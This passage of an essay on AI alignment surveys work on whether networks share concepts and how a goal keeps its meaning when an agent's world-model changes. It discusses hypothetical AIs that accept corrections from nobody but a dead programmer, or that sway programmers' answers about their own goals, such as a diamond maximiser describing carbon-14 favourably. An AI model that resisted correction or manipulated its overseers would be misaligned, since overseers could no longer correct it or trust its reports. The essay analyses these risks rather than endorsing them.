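Finding a concept would be much easier if all capable networks developed the same ones. Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that networks become more alike as they improve, whatever their design and training data, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*.

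Huh and colleagues tested this with about a thousand captioned photographs. For each photograph, they found the ten others that an image network represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. The score was the average fraction of the ten that matched, which would be about 0.01 for random lists. Better language models agreed more with image networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16. The researchers acknowledged that it was unclear whether this showed strong agreement with a lot of noise or just weak agreement.

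Researchers disagree about how strong the current evidence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming". It also reports that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with another measure that compares how the networks arrange the whole collection, not just the nearest neighbours.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that bigger networks can score higher on these measures just because they are bigger. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores the same networks get when the items are randomly re-paired. Most of the agreement about the overall arrangement then disappeared. Networks still agreed about which items are neighbours, even between pictures and text, but not about how far apart the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation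 Hypothesis?* (2026) tests relations and distances separately, at both small and large scales, and also finds more support for shared relations than for shared distances.

So the remaining evidence is that different networks represent the same things as similar. This helps with reference, because a complicated pattern of similarities can probably be matched in only one way. In the sealed-lamp example, swapping "on" and "off" changed nothing, but few such swaps among a thousand varied photographs would preserve which ones are similar to which. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* similarly argues that the world's complexity makes it easier to match two representations of it.

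But a list of neighbours doesn't show where a concept's boundary lies. Two networks could both place palms close to oaks, and bamboo a little further away, yet classify different ones as trees. A goal of protecting trees would then cover different plants depending on which network's concept it used.

The networks may also resemble one another because they all learned from photographs that people chose to take and sentences that people chose to write. Another commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* mentions studies in which people tended to group objects by shape, while dogs tended to group them by size and texture. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines whether the factors that supposedly make networks converge also make them more similar to human brains. Even if they do, those brains and networks share a human environment, so the result would be weaker evidence about a system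 that learned mainly from its own experiments.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can predict well without using the concepts people would expect. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions were very accurate for systems it hadn't seen.

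Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately. Newton's achievement was to explain them with a force that also applies to falling apples and the tides:

force ∝ (mass of the Sun × mass of the planet) / distance²

To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues gave it a little extra training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that already used the law internally should learn this task quickly and correctly, but theirs didn't. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got one that made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The network seemed to have learned separate rules for separate situations.

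Networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They often treated two different positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both. They represented what the prediction required, which was less than the whole board.

A designer who wanted to give the orbit network a goal about gravitational force might have found nothing suitable in it to attach the goal to, even though its predictions were excellent. This is consistent with the theorem about natural latents, which guarantees only that certain concepts can be calculated from any model that fully explains the observations. Vafa and colleagues applied a stricter test, which was whether the network relies on the concept when it learns something new. A goal must also be attached to a concept the network relies on in this way if it is to keep its meaning in new situations. But the network was small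 and trained only on orbits. A language model trained on physics textbooks has processed thousands of statements of Newton's law, though it may not use the law to predict orbits.

### Which features are the basic units?

In a small network, one might hope to find a single artificial neuron for each concept. In practice, most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and most concepts involve many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network, which takes a list *x* of activations from the first and converts it into a much longer list *f* that is mostly zeros. It then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum:

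*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *x* accurately and, in the usual version, penalises it for using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a name such as "diamond" or "legal language". If every network had one correct list of features, a designer could look up the feature she wanted.

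In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders find more basic features. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction of the network's activations, so the smaller autoencoders had missed information. Others could replace features that were already there. They then trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, to see whether these could be broken down. A feature for "Einstein" was a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The additional features found by the larger autoencoders were therefore not more basic.

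The autoencoder's size affects which concepts the designer finds. A small autoencoder might have one feature for gemstones, while a larger one has separate features for diamonds in rings, diamonds in drills and diamonds in packs of cards. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the purpose, which is sensible for studying a network. But when the designer is defining a goal, the autoencoder can't determine whether she meant gemstones in general or only diamonds.

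Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features from the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared autoencoders with different random starting points, a comparison Kirchner later proposed. With about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, only about 30% of the features matched. The language model was the same each time, so only the description of its concepts had changed. A goal attached to one of the unmatched features would therefore depend on the autoencoder's random starting point.

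A related tool, the *crosscoder*, can track concepts through further training. It learns one shared list of features for two versions of a network, such as those before and after training to hold conversations. Early results suggested that this training creates many new concepts. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that the penalty usually used to train crosscoders can make a feature look new when both versions have it. With a better method, they still found some features specific to the conversational model, including ones related to refusing requests and to false information. These results suggest that many of a network's features survive this kind of training. It is less clear whether a surviving feature still applies to the same cases, or whether the network still uses it for the same purpose.

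### Concepts that people lack

A network may also have useful concepts that no person has. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a good place to look for them because it learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human player.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the line of play it chose in a position from weaker lines it had considered. They kept a direction as a concept only if a weaker version of the network played more like AlphaZero after training on examples of it. The concept also had to be new, which they judged by whether it was easier to build from AlphaZero's own games than from human games.

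They then taught some of these concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster first tried a set of chess puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples of the same concepts, and finally tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final set than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The grandmasters extended their own concepts, whereas ELK tries to translate the machine's concepts into human ones. If people could learn the predictor's concepts in the same way, the translator's job would become easier. But there were only four players, with a few puzzles each, so practice or chance could explain the results. A player could also find the same moves as AlphaZero without having the same concept. A grandmaster might have learned only to spend longer on quiet moves that seem pointless at first, while the direction in AlphaZero's activations represents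 something more specific.

Chess also provides an independent check of a concept, because a good concept helps a player win. The operators of ARC's vault could study the predictor's concepts from examples in the same way, but they would have to rely on the camera to find out what had happened in each example.

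## Is choosing the new referent itself a question of values?

Even if the vault's operators understood every concept in the predictor, they would still have to decide which ones to care about. A new theory may offer several successors to an old concept, or a single successor that nobody has any feelings about. For such cases, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that if X turns out to be made of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. The name recalls "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for the old observations. Copernicus, for example, still had to explain why the Sun appears to rise. Yudkowsky argues that, similarly, learning what people are made of shouldn't by default change how much anyone cares about them. This is a claim about what people ought to value, and he allows that other considerations may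 override it.

### A species that values warmth

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world outside them to be warm, much as people want their friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Scientists then suggest that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Members of the species picture particles flying about, feel none of the pleasure they get from picturing a fire, and reject the theory, which scientists later prove right.

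They might despair and say that nothing in physics is warm at the lowest level, and that fast particles merely cause their nerves to produce a false feeling of warmth. Or they could conclude that valuable things can have parts, and that they had heat all along, because heat is this motion. Their feelings won't adjust by themselves, so they adopt the rule of picturing warmth whenever they picture fast particles. They will then still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

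The species' feelings respond only to its built-in picture of warmth, much like those of the person troubled by Democritus's atoms. Yudkowsky treats this as a fact about the species' psychology, not as evidence that heat is missing. Its scientists found that heat isn't basic, which doesn't mean there is no such thing as heat. Their finding is a reason for despair only if heat must be basic to be worth having, which no experiment shows.

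Yudkowsky chose heat as his example because its connection to particles is easy to picture. Heat flow is fast particles bumping into slow ones and passing on their speed, and melting is fast particles shaking apart the bonds in ice. It is much harder to picture how neurons form a mind, so a rule to care about neurons may feel like self-deception. Yudkowsky thinks the same argument applies anyway. A reader commenting on the Arbital page objects that heat as people experience it stays the same while theories change, so it should count as more basic. That would suit a species that valued only the feeling of warmth, but the species in Yudkowsky's example also wants warmth where nobody is there to feel it.

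### Why consistency can't decide

Yudkowsky compares three agents that have learned what heat is.

| Agent | Attitude to fast-moving particles | Does it want to change its values? |
|---|---|---|
| Confused | Loves warmth, feels nothing about particles | Yes, to end the conflict |
| Indifferent to heat | Doesn't care | No |
| Values physical heat | Cares as the species once cared about warmth | No |

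Suppose a pill could turn the indifferent agent into one that values physical heat, or the reverse. The agent that values heat would refuse the pill, because afterwards it would let the fires go out. The indifferent agent would refuse too, because it would start spending fuel on something it now considers worthless. The confused agent could end its conflict by becoming like either of them, so a desire for consistency gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

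Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the confused agent's existing intuitions. One is that it doesn't seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. He also suggests asking what you would value if you had always known that heat was molecular motion and nobody had ever told you to be upset about it, and the answer is probably warm rooms.

He concedes that someone could call the argument circular, because it says what people *should* do, and "should" is one of the notions that a scientific view of the world seems to threaten. He replies that the circle is at least self-consistent, since people who rescue the notion of "better" will agree afterwards that rescuing it was better. But his own comparison of the agents shows that self-consistency proves little, because someone who had given up on "better" would be consistent too, so the argument depends on the intuitions. Anyone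 half persuaded to stop caring can still change their mind, because people can't delete their emotions.

### One value, two successors

The default, "value Y as you valued X", is easy to apply when X has a single successor, but it doesn't settle what to value when X turns out to be two things. Suppose the species had always valued the burn of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same "warmth". In physics they are different, because chillies set off the nerves that detect heat without raising the temperature. The species could go on valuing both, or it could decide that the burn of chillies was never really what it cared about.

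A diamond maximiser faces this choice when it discovers neutrons. Most carbon atoms have six, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same chemical bonds, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. Let *U* be the old goal, *U*₁ a new goal that counts carbon-14, and *U*₂ one that doesn't. In any world without carbon-14,

*U*₁ = *U*₂ = *U*

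The agent's old model had only one kind of carbon, so both new goals are faithful to it. One could argue for *U*₁ because the agent has been counting carbon-14 without knowing it, at about one atom in a trillion. One could argue for *U*₂ because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen, which makes a diamond built from it a worse diamond. The choice hardly affects existing stones, but it could matter more for new ones, because a maximiser can make carbon-14 by bombarding nitrogen with neutrons.

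Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether people should care about it as they care about each other. A chimpanzee's brain is built much like a human's, with a smaller frontal cortex. Suppose everyone agrees that chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but can't use language with phrases nested inside phrases. A programmer who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has to say how much cortex is enough and whether such language is required. These choices determine whether the chimpanzee counts as a person, even though they may look technical. If LaPorte is right, speakers also decided what "jade" covers, but much less depended on that decision.

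The routine work can be at least partly separated from such decisions. A diamond maximiser could first attach "carbon" to carbon-12, which nobody disputes, then list the doubtful cases and ask someone about them.

### Values that grew from a mistake

Sometimes the old concept has no successor. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, built a moral theory on which caloric was the good thing about warm rooms, and then learned that caloric doesn't exist. It could value the closest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. It could stop valuing warmth. Or it could go back to the feelings it had before anyone thought of caloric and attach those to molecular motion, which Yudkowsky calls "rewind and rescue". He recommends the same to someone who believed that "good" means "commanded by God" and then stops believing in God.

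How far to rewind is another matter of judgement. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who believes in private property and starts to worry when she learns that her body keeps exchanging atoms with the public air. Her theory didn't rest on a mistake about atoms, so she can probably keep it and ignore the exchange. In other cases the arguments conflict. Explicit moral theories are often incoherent or cruel, which is a reason to discard them and start again from basic feelings. But many people's best principles are also explicit theories, and some came partly from false beliefs. Yudkowsky mentions that Christian theology helped create the movement against slavery. An atheist who discarded everything that came from theology might also discard the principle that slavery is wrong.

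Abram Demski examines a similar case in a follow-up essay that is also called *The Pointers Problem*. John Wentworth had asked what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts. At first this seems easy, since no ghost is unhappy. Demski makes it harder by imagining a society that bases almost all its morality on pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors. Its members are honest and hard-working, and don't murder their relatives, because the ancestors would mind. On learning the truth, they could do any of the following:

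- keep the same values and drop the explanation
- keep the values and treat "making the ancestors happy" as a more abstract idea that doesn't require the ancestors to be around
- drop everything they had justified by the ghosts, and keep pleasures such as beauty and dancing
- sort through their values, keeping those they would have reached anyway and dropping those that the belief in ghosts had distorted

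Demski sees a problem with an AI simply acting on its prediction of which of these a person would choose, because the person may not trust their own reaction. Someone who would stop valuing honesty out of shock doesn't want the AI to treat that reaction as their true opinion. They need help with the philosophy, and Demski considers this the essence of the problem.

One reader replied that few human values depend on a belief of this kind. People who stop believing in ghosts mostly go on protecting their families. This is a fair point about how people are likely to act, but it doesn't help much with practices that do depend on the belief. Another reader pointed out that even people who light incense for a ghost may have different motives. They may do it for the ghost's sake, to fit in, or because they like incense, and these motives lead to different behaviour once they stop believing in the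 ghost.

### Do people translate their values at all?

Yudkowsky's species tries to attach its feelings to physics. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI, argued in 2012 that people have mostly avoided doing this. He describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house, using a model of the world that contains everyday objects such as coins and sofas. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function refers to coins and the new model contains none.

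People use a model much like the robot's original one. According to Dai, it contains three kinds of things: the self, other people, and dumb matter. In this model, someone's pain is almost a label attached to that person, although physics contains no such labels. To be selfish, a person only has to treat the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else, while an agent whose model consisted of particles would need a long description of itself. Dai thinks that when people learn physics, they keep the everyday model and the values that go with it, and add some rules for when to use a physics formula. A doctor can therefore use chemistry to relieve pain without deciding which movements of particles *are* pain.

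Dai calls this clever but doubts it would keep working if people could run many copies of themselves or merge into groups without clear boundaries. He also thinks writers on the subject dismiss nihilism too quickly. Evolution assembled the everyday model haphazardly, so perhaps no translation is principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary moral choices. Religious people who lose their faith are weak evidence that humans can cope with a change of model, because their new model differs from the old one only in having no gods.

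Some readers saw no crisis. One remarked that learning about atoms had never made it difficult to eat an apple. This fits Dai's account, since someone who never tries to translate their values never finds out whether they can. Another reader replied with questions that people already face, such as when a fetus or an animal can feel pain that matters morally. A third argued that the problem is having too many acceptable translations rather than too few. That may not comfort someone who hates arbitrariness, but an agent in that position can still act, while the robot could not.

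### Selves that can be copied

Copies like those Dai discusses already exist. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, asks what "I" refers to when a language model uses the word. It could mean the current response, the whole conversation, the trained weights that can produce millions of conversations, or a series of related models. Humans don't normally need these distinctions, because each person has one body and one continuous memory.

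The choice of referent matters to anyone who cares about AI welfare. Suppose one set of weights holds a million conversations a day, and ending a self is a harm. If each conversation is a self, the company running the model causes a million harms a day. If the self is the weights, the company causes none until it deletes them. If the idea of a continuing self doesn't apply, the count is meaningless. The AI researcher Kulveit warns against assuming that welfare requires a lasting individual, or that discontinuity is bad for every kind of mind. He also criticises people who extend ideas from animal rights to AI, and those who picture AI systems as legal persons with property and contracts.

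He adds that deciding what counts as an AI's self may help create that self, whereas calling carbon-14 "carbon" doesn't change its nucleus. A language model adapts to what it predicts the user expects, and some of the text it produces becomes training data for later models. If people treat models as individuals who fear death, they may get models that behave that way and perhaps, he suggests, models that really suffer from that fear.

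Kulveit wrote *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* with a language model, Claude Opus 4, and warns readers not to take the essay's suggestions as the model's own preferences. One commenter argues that the alternative the essay offers is no less human, because it borrows Buddhist ideas about having no fixed self, and that a system that learned all its concepts from human writing has no others to use. Another commenter expects future models with long-term memory to see themselves as lasting individuals because they will be more like that. So the everyday concept of a self may fit some AI systems better than others, and there is little evidence about any particular system.

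### When nobody knows what to want

Most examples of ontological crises have an answer that seems fairly obvious to people. Peter McCluskey constructed one that doesn't in his blog post *Ontological Crises* (Bayesian Investor, 2018). A programmer who thinks in terms of Newtonian physics gives an AI the rule that only people who exist at the present moment matter morally. The programmer then dies, and the AI accepts corrections from nobody else. Later, people from Earth settle in other galaxies, and the AI has to apply the rule using a model based on relativity, in which the universe has no single present moment.

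The AI could use the present as its own motion defines it. Its motion shifts the time that counts as "now" in a distant galaxy by

shift in years = (speed / speed of light) × distance in light-years

An AI on the equator moves at about 465 metres per second as the Earth turns. For a galaxy 100 million light-years away, the shift can be 155 years in one direction and, twelve hours later, 155 years in the other. A colonist there could start and stop mattering every day, and two copies of the AI on different spacecraft could disagree about the colonist without disagreeing about any fact. McCluskey considers several other rules:

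- Choose one standard of motion for everyone, like an official time zone. The choice looks arbitrary.
- Count only people whose birth the AI could in principle have seen by now. The colonists would not matter until 100 million years after they were born.
- Count everyone whose birth the AI can no longer affect. This includes perhaps astronomical numbers of the colonists' descendants.
- Conclude that the programmer was wrong, and that it never matters when a person is born.
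- Guess what the programmer would have chosen if he had given up the rule.

The AI's own present is closest to the criterion the programmer had in mind, while the other rules are meant to serve whatever led him to adopt it. If the programmer would have abandoned his rule on learning about relativity, McCluskey would prefer the last option. McCluskey therefore stipulates that the programmer would have kept the rule, and admits that he doesn't know what he himself would want in that case. He dislikes the programmer's rule, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that. A search for the closest translation, like de Blanc's, would choose the AI's own present, and very few people would call the result a success.

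### Must an agent's goals change as it learns?

According to a common argument, a rational agent will never change its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal and would be less likely to achieve the goal after replacing it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, objects that this treats the goal as entirely separate from the agent's understanding of the world. An agent understands its goal in its own terms, so its understanding of the goal will probably change as it learns. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen about a machine that maximises paper clips. If the machine has used up all the paper and people, are the bent wires it keeps making still paper clips?

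The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligence with such a rigid idea of a paper clip, but points out that failing to imagine something doesn't prove that it can't exist. A goal in the everyday sense is an idea that one can understand better or worse, but an agent can apply a utility function without asking what it is for. AIXI-atomic, for example, kept counting type-6 atoms after it had seen the evidence for quantum physics.

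Totschnig's "may very well" is therefore safer than "must", but he has found a real gap in the argument he attacks. Suppose the diamond maximiser considers replacing *U* with *U*₁ or *U*₂. Both match *U* perfectly wherever *U* gives a clear answer, so the agent can't reject either for departing from its goal. Its desire to keep the goal doesn't determine which replacement would keep it. But this allows the goal to change only in cases it had left open, and gives no reason to expect that learning physics will make a diamond maximiser care about justice.

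Totschnig further claims that an agent's understanding also affects whether it considers a goal *valid*. As Dennis explains it, goals get their force from higher-level values, so an agent could drop a goal that no longer served those values. She notes that a designer could build this with one utility function that chooses among others. Such an agent might stop making paper clips once there were enough, but the top-level function would still be fixed, and someone would have to define its terms.

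### Asking the programmers

If the choice depends on values, one safeguard is for the agent to ask its programmers, whose values it is meant to serve. But, as before, it may be unable to find them if its definition of a programmer mentions carbon atoms. It also can't ask them what "programmer" now means, because it would first have to identify them.

An agent can avoid this regress if it asks its programmers before giving up its old model. It could run both models side by side, use the old one to find the programmers, and first ask them what "programmer" should refer to in the new one. It doesn't need a complete definition to find them, because it can recognise the engineer at the keyboard even if it can't decide whether a chimpanzee is a person. The method fails if the agent has already discarded the old model, or if, as in McCluskey's story, the only person it would listen to is dead.

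The word "programmer" can also raise questions of value. Suppose three programmers vote on carbon-14, and one has made five copies of herself that run on a computer. She outvotes her two colleagues if each copy has a vote, but may lose if the copies share one. The agent can't settle this by another vote without first deciding who may take part.

Even when it is clear whom to ask, the programmers may not know what they want, like McCluskey, or may not trust their first reaction, like Demski's believers in ghosts. Demski suggests that an AI should pursue people's values using models that, by those people's own standards, track what they care about. He compares this to trusting an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed someone is, even if the psychiatrist thinks of depression as several interacting problems rather than one condition. People could then leave many decisions to the AI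 without approving each one. But they would need standards for what makes one account of depression better than another, and they would have to be right that the AI meets those standards.

An agent that learns its goal by asking may also have a reason to influence the reply. If carbon-14 is easy to make, a "yes" lets the diamond maximiser count more material as diamond, so it might describe carbon-14 favourably. Demski discusses preventing this manipulation by serving the person's current values, before the AI has had a chance to affect them. The agent would then gain nothing by persuasion. But the programmer had no view about carbon-14 before the conversation, which is why the agent needed to ask, and any explanation detailed enough to give her a view could also influence which view she forms.
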